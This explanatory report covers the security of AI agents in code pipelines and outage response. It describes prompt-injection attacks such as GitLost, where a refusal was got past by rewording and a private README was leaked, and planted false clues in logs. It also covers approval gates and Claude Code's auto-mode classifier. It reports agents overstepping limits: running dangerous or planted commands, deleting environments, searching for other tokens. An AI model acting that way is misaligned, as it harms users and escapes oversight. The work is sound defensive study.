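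Existing scanners found at most 78 of the 496 confirmed cases. This comparison favours the new scanner, because all 496 came from its own reports. A manual check of 400 alerts that only the other tools had raised found 13 real cases that the new scanner had missed. More seriously, the new scanner follows text from places such as titles, descriptions, comments and branch names, but not from a configuration file in the contributor's branch, which was the most effective route in GitInject. Scanning a workflow takes a fraction of a second, so a project can scan all of its workflows. It still needs to run live tests on any workflow that lets an agent review outsiders' code, even if the scan finds nothing.

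## GitHub Agentic Workflows: separating what an agent reads from what it can change

An agent that sorts bug reports has to read text from strangers, and nobody can rely on a current model to ignore every instruction hidden in that text. GitHub designed its Agentic Workflows on the assumption that the agent will follow some of those instructions. The agent can read the repository but can't change it. It proposes changes, and a separate job with write permission makes the ones that pass a series of checks.

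GitHub opened Agentic Workflows to early users in February 2026 and began a public preview in June. It became generally available on 28 October for every repository on github.com, including those on free plans (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). GitHub doesn't intend it to replace ordinary build, test and release jobs.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, gives the most detailed account of the design. "Safe outputs" is GitHub's name for the changes an agent may request, and MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. The specification describes what the software must do, so it is better evidence of the design than of how well the code follows it.

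### One request, from issue to comment

Suppose a maintainer wants an agent to read each new issue and post one comment asking for any missing details. The maintainer writes a text file that describes the job and lists the kinds of change the agent may request, with a limit on the number of each. A compiler turns this file into an ordinary GitHub workflow. In strict mode, which is the default, the compiler rejects any workflow that gives the agent itself permission to write. The compiler runs before the workflow receives any issue text, so a prompt injection in an issue can't influence it.

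When someone opens an issue, the workflow first cleans up the text. For example, it removes links to unapproved sites and cuts off anything beyond half a megabyte, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*. This stops tricks that depend on formatting or length, but an instruction in plain English passes through unchanged.

The agent then starts in a container, a sealed-off part of the machine, behind a firewall that lets it reach only listed sites. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the agent has no access to the key for its model, because a separate proxy holds the key and forwards the agent's requests. Another container holds the token for reading GitHub.

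GitHub advertises this on its project page as an agent with zero secrets, though the specification allows the agent a read-only token. The agent can also still use a hidden key, because any code in its container can send requests to the model through the proxy. A hijacked agent could therefore run up a bill, as in GitInject. The default spending caps limit this to $10 per run and $50 per day for each workflow.

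To comment, the agent calls a tool that appears to post comments. The tool only checks the format of the request, adds a line to a file and reports success, although nothing has appeared on GitHub. When the agent finishes, the workflow passes the file to another job.

That job uses a second model to look for prompt injection, leaked credentials and malicious code. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the check runs automatically whenever a workflow uses safe outputs. If the model finds a threat, or the check crashes, the workflow stops before it writes anything. More recently, GitHub's project page has described a choice between blocking suspicious requests and sending them for review.

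The last job has permission to write, and it runs ordinary code. It rechecks the format of each request and counts the requests. If the limit is one comment and the agent requests 500, the job rejects all 500 instead of posting the first. It then cleans up the text, removes links to sites the maintainer hasn't allowed, and checks which repository each request would change. A request that fails any of these checks is not sent to GitHub.

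The job's permissions are narrow too. A job that creates issues has no permission to open pull requests. By default, the job can write only to the repository where the workflow runs, and the comment goes on the issue that started the run. Maintainers can list other repositories by their exact names or let the agent choose a different issue. They can also preview the requests without carrying them out, or require a person to approve them first.

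### What still holds if the model is deceived

GitHub describes the protections as three layers. The lowest consists of the virtual machine, the containers and the firewall. This layer still works if an attacker gains complete control of the agent's container, but not if the attacker finds a flaw in the container software or the operating system.

The next layer is the configuration, which sets what parts the system has and which of them gets each token. It depends on the maintainer making sensible choices. The layer above it is the plan, which sets the order of the jobs and what each may pass to the next. The plan prevents a hijacked agent from posting a comment directly, because the agent can only add to a file that another job will check.

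Together these layers support the claim that an attacker who fully controls the agent still can't directly change the repository. This doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so it applies equally to weak and strong models. Cline had also denied its triage agent permission to push code, but left it a route to the release job through the shared cache.

GitHub has also partly dealt with that problem. The specification requires agents to keep the files they save for later runs in separate caches, based on how much the workflow trusts the content it reads. A run that strangers can influence may read files saved by a more trusted run, but it can't save files that more trusted runs will later use. This rule covers the agents' saved files, while the protection of packages that a release job restores depends on a separate change GitHub made to cache permissions in June.

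The word "directly" matters because a hijacked agent can still request a change that the maintainer has allowed. GitHub acknowledges in the specification that the agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within the limits. A misleading code review, like those in GitInject, has the right format and contains no credentials, so it would pass the fixed checks.

Pull requests are also difficult to secure, because the agent has to edit files in a folder where a component with a token later runs git. The specification describes how an agent could plant false settings there to make the component use a different folder. GitHub has added several protections, including a compiler-generated list of approved folders, but concedes that some redirection is still possible. Somebody therefore has to review the resulting pull request, even though the agent never held the token.

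Maintainers can also bypass GitHub's protections, which, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. For instance, if a maintainer added a script that pasted the agent's answer into a command, none of GitHub's checks would apply to that command.

### How GitLost put private text in a public comment

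When the public preview began in June, GitHub (2026) presented the system as "Security-first by design". Less than four weeks later, the security company Noma published an attack on it. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and text and could reply with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

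Noma opened a public issue that looked like a request from a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting. In it, Noma asked for the contents of a private repository's README, the file that introduces a project, among other things. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched README files from a public and a private repository, and both appeared in a public comment.

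The only access to the organisation the attacker needed was the ability to open an issue. Checking who started the workflow might not have stopped the attack, because the organisation's own automation assigned the issue.

The agent's guardrails blocked some attempts. Levi tried variations and found that the model complied when the request began with "Additionally". This is good evidence that a model's refusal is not a dependable barrier, since an attacker can keep rephrasing. Much of the press coverage credited the word itself, which success after repeated attempts only weakly supports.

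This attack did not require the agent to write to GitHub directly. The agent requested one comment, which was an allowed type of change, within the limit and in the right repository. The writing job could check all of this correctly and still publish the private file, because it did not check where the text came from.

The threat-detection model was unlikely to detect the leak. It examines the requested changes and the agent's instructions, but not the repositories. A README usually contains no passwords, and a private one reads much like a public one. To recognise the leak, the model would have needed information showing that the text came from a private repository and that the comment would be public.

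An agent can leak data through any output that allows free text. A comment can hold tens of thousands of characters, enough to publish a whole README. If the agent could only choose one of eight labels, each choice would carry three bits. At one label per run and eight bits per character, an attacker would need about 2,700 runs to leak a file of 1,000 characters. Limiting what each output can contain therefore does much more to prevent leaks than limiting the number of comments.

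Deleting the comment wouldn't undo the leak, because anyone could have copied it, and GitHub emails new comments to people who follow the issue. Noma ran the demonstration in its own repository, and there is no report of anyone using the method to steal a real organisation's code.

### The tested settings and GitHub's response

The workflow in Noma's test had more access than GitHub gives an agent by default. According to GitHub's guide to tokens, an agent needs an additional token to work across repositories, and the user has to create it. Somebody therefore had to give the agent access to the private files. With only the default token, the agent could have read the same malicious issue but could not have read or posted the private README.

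Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* therefore blames an over-permissioned workflow and a guardrail that the attacker could get past by changing the wording, more than a lack of defences. This is fairer than treating every Agentic Workflow as vulnerable. In *Security Architecture*, GitHub also acknowledges that the planning layer doesn't protect against badly allocated permissions. But GitHub's product allowed this combination of settings, and maintainers have understandable reasons to want it. For example, an agent that can read related repositories may recognise that a public bug report concerns a problem the company is already fixing privately.

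GitHub said little publicly when the attack was disclosed. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma had told GitHub about the flaw and published with GitHub's knowledge. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub didn't respond to questions from The Register and hadn't added Noma's proposed warning about sharing keys between repositories to its documentation. *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, from a newsletter by the security vendor Kiteworks, later asserted that GitHub had updated the documentation, but didn't describe the change.

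The October specification lists the exposure of private data in public places as a threat, and one of its examples is an agent that includes private source code in a request to a public repository. By default, private workflows now have restrictions on what they may send to public places. In strict mode, the compiler rejects any workflow that turns these restrictions off, but outside strict mode it only issues a warning.

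This is the right kind of protection against GitLost, because it depends on where information comes from and where it is going, not on how persuasive the issue is. In *Under the hood*, GitHub had already promised controls based on whether a repository is public or private, so the protection may not be a response to Noma's work. It also might not have stopped the attack, because the specification refers to "private workflows", while the GitLost workflow ran in a public repository and used an added token to read a private one. A team with a similar arrangement should test the protection with a harmless private file before relying on the default.

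### Willison's three conditions

GitLost closely resembles an attack that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated in 2025. They used a malicious public issue to make an agent reveal information from its user's private repositories. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison explained the attack using the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. If any one is missing, an attacker can't use the agent to steal private data in this way.

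In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi applies the same test. The additional token gave the agent access to private data, the issue supplied the attacker's text, and the comment provided a way to send the data out. GitHub's firewall couldn't block the comment because the maintainer had deliberately allowed comments.

GitHub now uses Willison's term on its project page and presents its layers as a defence against all three parts. But the page defines private data as "secrets and credentials". An agent that cannot see any passwords may still be able to read every private repository in the company, so source code needs protection beyond this isolation.

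Removing the additional token would have been the simplest way to prevent GitLost. Without it, the agent could not look for related private work, but it could still sort issues and ask for missing details. If the private information is essential, the team could have the agent write its answer where only employees can see it and let an employee decide what to tell the public.

The team could also keep the attacker's text away from the agent. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that hides content according to its author's relationship to the project and whether someone has vetted it. This is harder to evade than a search for suspicious phrases, which attackers can reword. The filter would suit an agent that updates documentation from merged code, but it is much less useful for triage, where the agent has to read unvetted text from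 strangers.

### CaMeL: keeping track of where information came from

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) propose a more thorough solution in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their system, CaMeL, uses two models. One reads only the trusted user's request and writes a short program to fulfil it. The other extracts information from untrusted text but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of information came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

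Suppose the maintainer asks CaMeL to read an issue and comment on it. The planning model writes a program with those two steps, without seeing the issue. If the issue contains a request for a private README, the request may fool the reading model, but that model has no tool for fetching the file and can't add a step to the program. Even if the maintainer had also asked for private files, a rule could stop the interpreter from putting their contents in a public comment.

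CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't change the planned sequence of actions and that information goes only where the rules permit. It doesn't guarantee that an answer is true, so a stranger could still fool the reading model into writing a misleading review. Someone also has to write good rules. If the rules are too strict, the system will keep asking for permission.

It is also a poor fit for tasks in which the untrusted text determines what to do next. To reproduce a bug, an agent may have to follow a stranger's instructions, look at the result and choose another test. Repairing a failed build is similar, because the error message determines which files the agent should open. A program written in advance can include some branches but can't cover every possible fault.

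CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text by which model use is priced. AgentDojo missed most of GitInject's live attacks, but this matters less here because CaMeL's guarantees come from how its interpreter works rather than from its benchmark results. A bigger limitation is that AgentDojo's tasks involve things like email, travel and banking. The drop in completed tasks could be much larger in pipeline work, where agents constantly adjust to what they read.

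### Simpler patterns and Meta's Rule of Two

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collects six simpler options. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with serious consequences. GitHub's system is more permissive because the agent reads the issue and may then request any change on the maintainer's list.

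The strictest pattern lets the model choose from a fixed menu of actions but never shows it the results, so an injection in the results can't affect the model, but the agent can't investigate anything. Another pattern has the model commit to a plan before it reads untrusted text. The text then can't add new actions, but it can still affect the content of planned ones. If the plan included reading a private file and posting a public comment, an attacker could try to get the file's contents into the comment.

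A third pattern would work well for triage. A separate model reads each issue in isolation and may return only something short and predictable, such as one label from a list. Ordinary code then applies the label. A malicious issue could get the wrong label, but it couldn't affect other issues or cause a private file to be published. The project could no longer send a tailored reply to the person who reported the bug. The paper works through ten example applications but doesn't measure how many fewer tasks agents complete under these patterns.

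Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply because it doesn't require a new system. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the team should have another reliable way to validate them. Microsoft recommends much the same rule for workflows.

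The GitLost workflow had all three properties, so the rule would not have allowed it to run unattended. A team could still run it if a person checked where the text of each comment came from before approving it. Another model might do the checking, but a guardrail that fails when an attacker rewords the request is hard to rely on.

The Rule of Two guides design decisions but doesn't prove anything about a particular agent. Meta didn't publish a measurement of how many useful tasks the rule excludes. Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do serious harm without access to private data, for example by deleting files. An agent with only two of the properties is therefore safer from data theft but may still need other limits.

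Counting the properties correctly also requires knowing what the agent can reach. A reviewer who didn't know about the shared cache could have counted only two properties for Cline's triage agent and let it run unattended.

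## Agents that respond to outages

An agent that repairs outages can easily have all three of the properties in Meta's Rule of Two. It reads logs that may contain text from strangers, it can see private systems, and it is most useful if it can change them. Under the rule, a person should approve its actions. But a delay does more harm here than in most of a pipeline. For example, a shop that can't take payments for another ten minutes loses sales, which is worse than a bug report being labeled ten minutes late.

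### From alarm to repair with AWS Ops Agent

AWS Ops Agent is a commercial agent that responds to outages. It was called DevOps Agent until December 2026, when Amazon announced that the new version was generally available, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026). An investigation can start from a support ticket, an alarm or a person's request, as AWS's *Autonomous incident response* explains.

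*AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an agent that investigates when a company's firewall blocks legitimate traffic. An alarm starts a small program, which signs the alarm message and sends it to the agent. The agent reads the firewall's logs and rules, the network routes and the record of recent changes, then names the likely cause and proposes a fix. If the company has connected its code and pipeline, the agent can also trace the fault to the change that introduced it.

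For most of 2026 the agent could investigate but not repair anything. According to AWS's *Document history*, the agent first gained the ability to make changes on 25 August. On 2 December AWS added instructions for running a repair plan one stage at a time, stopping it partway and rolling it back.

According to AWS, each proposal lists the exact operation, the resource it would change and the steps for undoing it, and nothing runs until a person approves. The agent checks that the action is still safe just before applying it, and afterwards checks whether the problem has gone away. The second check is needed because a command can succeed without fixing the problem, as when a restart finishes normally but the service fails again a minute later.

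### What the agent may change

The agent can read logs and settings without asking, but it needs approval for every change. An "Agent Space" lists the accounts and tools it may use. Takayama (2026) tested this process in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* and quoted the relevant documentation.

By default, the agent has no role that allows changes, so an administrator first has to give it one. AWS's ready-made role covers almost every operation on every resource, except in the services that manage identities and credentials. The documentation calls this role a ceiling on the agent's permissions. When a person approves an action, the agent gets a temporary credential for that operation alone, and only if the operation is on a list that AWS maintains.

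The agent also refuses some operations even if the role allows them and a person has approved them. It won't delete resources such as servers, databases or storage, so it should refuse to do what Kiro did when it deleted and recreated an environment. Nor will it alter the boundaries on its own permissions. These refusals don't rule out every destructive action, since a bad network route can take a service offline without deleting anything.

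Takayama tried two of AWS's demonstration faults. In one, a missing firewall rule cut an application off from its database. The agent prepared a repair plan but couldn't carry it out, because adding a firewall rule wasn't on the list of permitted actions. In the other, a network route was missing. Takayama approved the repair, the agent added the route, and the application recovered. These tests show that the controls work roughly as described, but each fault had a single cause and came from AWS's own example.

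Microsoft's competing product, Azure SRE Agent, can work with less supervision. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.) It asks before each change in Review mode but can act alone in Autonomous mode. The mode is separate from the agent's permissions, so an agent in Autonomous mode still can't change anything its account has no access to. Microsoft also blocks the agent from deleting anything.

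The agent can, though, run any Azure command within its permissions. Microsoft's examples include assigning roles, so an agent given a powerful account could change who has access to what. That is close to control-plane authority, and AWS's standard role excludes it. Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode and to limit an agent on live systems to one group of resources.

### The value of a faster repair

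When something breaks at 2 a.m., an engineer has to wake up, log in and piece together evidence from logs, deployment records, settings and monitoring tools. AWS says this routinely takes hours. An agent can start within seconds and search all of these sources at once. Even if it never repairs anything, it can have a summary ready by the time the engineer logs in.

New Relic (2026), which sells monitoring software and its own outage agents, says high-impact outages cost businesses an average of $74 million a year. AWS claims its agent resolves incidents three to five times faster, according to Help Net Security's *Amazon sends AI agents into pen testing and DevOps* (2026). Both companies profit if customers believe these figures, and neither explains in these sources how it measured them.

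Coding agents may also be adding to the number of outages. In a survey that New Relic cites, 94% of leaders rated AI-generated code as higher quality when it was reviewed, but 78% reported more incidents after deployment. More code could explain some of that increase, since companies that ship more changes usually have more incidents.

A faster diagnosis shortens only part of an outage. If an outage lasts 90 minutes and engineers spend 60 of them looking for the cause, an agent that finds it in five minutes cuts the total to 35. Sometimes the repair takes much longer than the search. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million devices. The company had a fix in 79 minutes, but recovery took days, according to slides from the *ITBench* project, a benchmark for IT agents.

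### How a repair can prolong an outage

During an outage the evidence is usually incomplete. A server that has crashed stops sending logs, and a healthy component that depends on the broken one often produces the most errors. If a database slows down, for example, the checkout page may produce thousands of errors while the database produces none. An agent that looks for the cause by counting errors will wrongly identify the checkout page.

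A plausible wrong answer can be worse than no answer, because engineers may spend half an hour acting on it and stop looking for other causes. AWS's product now shows a preliminary cause while the full investigation continues. This is useful if the early guess is usually right, but a tired engineer may not wait for the full investigation to finish.

A remedy can also make an outage harder to diagnose. A restart clears the server's memory, which may have held the only trace of the fault. If the agent restarts a server and changes a setting at the same time, nobody can tell which one helped. A remedy can also cause a second failure. When fifty servers restart together, they may all reconnect to the database at once and overload it.

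### A restart, a rollback and a database change

Suppose a shop's checkout starts to fail soon after a release, and each minute costs $2,000. An agent could propose any of three remedies.

The agent could restart the checkout servers. If that's the wrong remedy, the shop loses about three minutes and whatever evidence was in memory. It could roll back to the previous release, which would waste ten minutes if the release wasn't the cause. Or it could decide that damaged order records are making the checkout fail, and rewrite them. If it's wrong, engineers may need four hours to restore the database from a backup.

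At $2,000 a minute, a five-minute approval costs $10,000, while a wrong database change costs $480,000. Requiring approval is therefore worth the delay if more than 2.1% of the agent's proposed database changes, or about one in 48, would be wrong. At night, when approval might take 20 minutes, the threshold is 8.3%.

| Remedy | Cost if wrong | Error rate above which a 5-minute approval pays | Error rate above which a 20-minute approval pays |
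|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | $6,000 | Never | Never |
| Rollback | $20,000 | 50% | Never |
| Database change | $480,000 | 2.1% | 8.3% |

These numbers are invented, and they assume that the reviewer catches every mistake. If reviewers catch only half, the thresholds double. But the differences between the rows are large enough to remain even if the estimates are quite bad. A team could reasonably let an agent save a copy of a server's memory and restart the server by itself at 3 a.m., but still wake somebody for a database change.

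The middle row can be misleading, because a rollback is low-risk only if the old program still works with the current data. If the new release changed the format of the order records, the old version may be unable to read orders placed since then, and the rollback becomes as risky as a database change. AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* advises teams to share data about their changes, so that others can diagnose a failed change faster if it can't be rolled back. An agent needs the same information before it proposes a rollback.

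### The October 2025 AWS outage

Automation can cause a huge outage even without a language model. On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, became unreachable in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. Amazon publicly attributed the failure to a bug in the software that maintains DynamoDB's internet addresses.

Two copies of a program were updating the addresses at the same time, and one was unusually slow. The slow copy had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan, the other copy had installed a later one. The slow copy overwrote that later plan with its old one. The other copy then deleted old plans, including the one now in use, which removed every address for the service. The software couldn't repair this, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

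DynamoDB recovered after about three hours, but other services had trouble well into the next afternoon, partly because of a second automated system. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, test each server's health and remove those that fail. During the recovery, some working servers failed these tests, and the load balancers removed them. Engineers eventually turned off the automatic removal.

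Replacing a language model with ordinary code would therefore not remove the risk of a harmful repair.

Stale checks are a particular danger for agents that wait for approval. An agent may draw up a plan at 3:00, and the engineer may approve it at 3:20, after a colleague has repaired part of the system. AWS Ops Agent's check before each action should help, provided it uses the system's current state rather than its state when the agent made the plan.

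### Diagnosis and repair in ITBench and AIOpsLab

Researchers test outage agents by breaking a system on purpose. Jha and colleagues (2025) reported in *ITBench* that agents using the best models of the time resolved only 13.8% of the outage scenarios. The published version has 102 scenarios, including some on security compliance and managing cloud costs.

The latest scores come from a narrower test, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. The agent gets a saved snapshot of an outage in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. It has to name the components responsible but doesn't repair anything. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score in late November 2026, at 56.2%. The newer GPT-6 Astra was also tested but wasn't among the top three. It averaged 12.9 steps, the fewest of any model, so it may have stopped investigating too early.

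The 56.2% score is "average precision at full recall", not the share of outages the model solved. The term suggests that an answer has to include every component responsible and loses marks for naming others. The rise from 13.8% to 56.2% doesn't measure progress, because the older figure is for resolving outages in a running system and the newer one is for diagnosis from saved data.

AIOpsLab, a benchmark built by Microsoft researchers and others, introduces faults into small but realistic applications and sets separate tasks for noticing, locating, explaining and repairing them. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) ran an agent based on GPT-4.1 on 12 of these tasks, three times each. In nine runs of each kind of task, the agent noticed the fault in eight, located it in six, repaired it in four and explained it in none.

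Agents may have appeared to repair faults they couldn't explain partly because diagnosis and repair were separate tasks, tested in different runs. An agent can also sometimes find a repair by trial and error. Strict marking of diagnoses may be another reason. *SREGym* (2026), a newer benchmark, criticises earlier ones for requiring an exact label, because agents often give a correct diagnosis in other words and get no credit. It instead uses a model to judge the diagnosis against a checklist, and it judges the repair separately, partly by whether users' requests succeed again.

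A team choosing what to automate needs results for both diagnosis and repair. Good diagnosis justifies letting an agent brief the engineer on duty, even if its repairs are poor. An agent that repairs a fault without understanding the cause is harder to trust, because the fault may come back and the agent's next guess may do damage. The AIOpsLab results are for a model from April 2025, and ITBench-AA doesn't test repair, so neither shows how often today's best models can repair a live system safely.

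### Manipulated logs

These benchmarks assume that the logs are trustworthy, but outsiders can often insert text into them. If someone looks up a nonexistent user on a website, the error message in the log may include the name they typed. Pasquini and colleagues used such errors to plant a false explanation of a fault and a harmful remedy, with only the access that any visitor has. The failed requests could also trigger the alert that started the agent, so the attacker could choose when it ran.

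The researchers tested two agent designs, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on three sample applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They tried to get the agents to add an untrusted source of software, go back to a version with a known security hole, or weaken a security setting. In 180 trials, the agents adopted the harmful remedy about 90% of the time. GPT-4.1 did somewhat better than GPT-4o, but still adopted it in 84% of its trials.

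A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the remedy, so a person could still have refused it. But the agents sometimes added true details about the system that the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of a program. An engineer who checked those details would find them correct and might then trust the rest of the proposal.

In a smaller test, ordinary prompt injections, which openly tell the agent to ignore its instructions, failed every time, and the agent often recognised them as an attack. A false clue is harder to recognise because it looks like help with the job the agent is already doing. Two commercial-grade detectors, from Microsoft and Meta, missed all of the planted text, and a third caught 15% of it.

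As a defence, Pasquini and colleagues built a filter called AIOpsShield. Before the agent goes into service, the filter sends marked text to the application and checks where it appears in the logs. From then on, it replaces anything in those places with a neutral label, such as "User 12", before the agent sees it. Engineers can still read the original. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded.

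The filter barely affected the agent's ordinary work, with 17 of 36 AIOpsLab runs completed with it and 18 without. However, the faults in those runs were a wrong port number and a missing database user, which an agent can find without knowing what any visitor typed. Some real outages begin when one strange request crashes a service, in which case the text the filter hides may be the most important clue. The filter can also miss a place that the setup didn't find, or a log entry with no regular structure, and it doesn't protect against an attacker who can tamper with the agent's tools.

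*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested a different attack on eight somewhat newer models in April 2026. It gave them cloud logs containing commands disguised as repair instructions. The test intercepted every command, so nothing ran. When the models had permission to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B tried to run the planted command in 86.2% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

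Despite Sonnet's zero, in 19.4% of trials it tried some other command that the study classed as dangerous. Even without an attacker, Opus 4.6 tried a dangerous command in 18% of trials and Llama in 44%. The logs in those trials were harmless, and some described repairs that were already finished. These rates are approximate because Shah sorted the commands with simple text patterns, which can misclassify a legitimate repair.

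Telling the models to report their findings and not to fix anything reduced how often they ran the planted commands to below 2% for every model except Llama, which stayed at 30%. Removing the tools that make changes would have reduced the rate to zero for all of them, though the agent's report could still be misleading, like the reviews in GitInject.

Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, or a commercial product such as AWS Ops Agent. Newer models may well be harder to fool. A company could test its own agent by planting a harmless false clue in the logs of a test system and checking whether the clue appears in the repair plan.

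## Who approves an agent's actions: people, rules or another model

An approval gate makes an action wait until a person, a fixed rule or another model allows it. AWS Ops Agent requires approval when it proposes a repair, and by then the engineer on duty is already paying attention. A coding agent shows a permission prompt before it runs a command or contacts a website, and the developer clicks to allow or refuse the action. This may happen dozens of times on an ordinary afternoon, and the developer may eventually click without reading the prompts.

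### Why people stop reading the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of approval prompts. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

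Anthropic's better evidence is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. A research vendor paid them to code with the agent but didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

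The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code, and developers with a live database at stake probably do better. But low stakes alone don't explain the decline, because the stakes were just as low at the start of a session as at the end. Each harmless request makes people a little less likely to examine the next one, an effect usually called approval fatigue.

Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any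 code.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) advises software makers not to use a person's past clicks to decide which actions no longer need approval. The study interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that people look less closely when they trust the agent or are short of time. Someone who approved 200 commands in a row may have been too tired to check each one.

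Users seem to change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. Watching the work as a whole may well be a better use of attention than approving each step, provided that users do watch it.

### Bainbridge on occasional supervision

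Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can add to, rather than remove, the problems with its human operators. Designers automate the parts they know how to automate, then leave the operator to monitor the machine and do whatever is left. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's point that removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

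To take over from a machine, people need to understand the process, which they learn mostly by running it themselves. They also need to know its current state, which takes time to work out. A developer who used to deploy by hand would notice that a familiar command had an unfamiliar target, but may no longer notice after six months of approving an agent's deployments.

Bainbridge also drew on vigilance experiments. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post on the paper, quotes the conclusion that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention to something on which very little happens. This suggests that human review may become less reliable as agents improve. If the error rate falls from one command in 20 to one in 2,000, the reviewer loses the regular reminders to stay alert, may approve commands for weeks without seeing a mistake, and will be poorly prepared to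 catch a serious one.

People seem to pay attention to larger and rarer decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Many of those plan rejections are surely about taste, not danger, but people usually have to read a plan to reject it. A team could therefore ask for one approval before a deployment, with a clear account of what will change, instead of fifty approvals along the way.

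### How auto mode works

Anthropic responded with auto mode, introduced in 2026, in which a model takes over most approvals. The agent can read files and edit the current project without a check, because developers can reverse the edits with version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch) that allows or blocks each action.

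The classifier first makes a quick decision on whether to allow the action, with instructions to block it if in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step, and can reverse the block. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results of earlier actions, which may contain instructions from someone other than the user.

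Anthropic supplies more than 20 rules about what to block, covering actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, turning off logging and running production deployments. In one of its examples, an agent gets a login error and starts searching files for other tokens, which is how the PocketOS deletion began. The classifier should block the search because any token the agent finds may be meant for another job.

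When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, a person takes over. In an automatic pipeline, there may be nobody to take over, in which case the run ends. Ending the run is a sensible default for most jobs, but stopping halfway through a migration can cause problems too.

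### The two error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. In a separate test, it allowed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that Anthropic calls overeager, meaning that the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

The two percentages have different denominators, so they can't be added or compared directly. The classifier would wrongly block four of every 1,000 harmless actions and wrongly allow 170 of every 1,000 overeager ones. Those wrongly allowed actions would be less than 17% of everything an agent does, because most actions are harmless.

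Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 990 are harmless and ten are overeager. The classifier would block about four of the harmless actions and about eight of the overeager ones, letting the other two overeager actions through. If only one of the 1,000 actions were overeager, most blocks would be false alarms, and the classifier would still miss the overeager action about one time in six. Anthropic doesn't say how common overeager actions are, so readers can't calculate from these rates how many get through in practice.

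The 17% is also imprecise. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic could have made the classifier stricter. The quick check alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 0.4% for the full classifier. That many interruptions might be acceptable for an agent that can reach a customer database. But if a person had to deal with each of them, approval fatigue would return.

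In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

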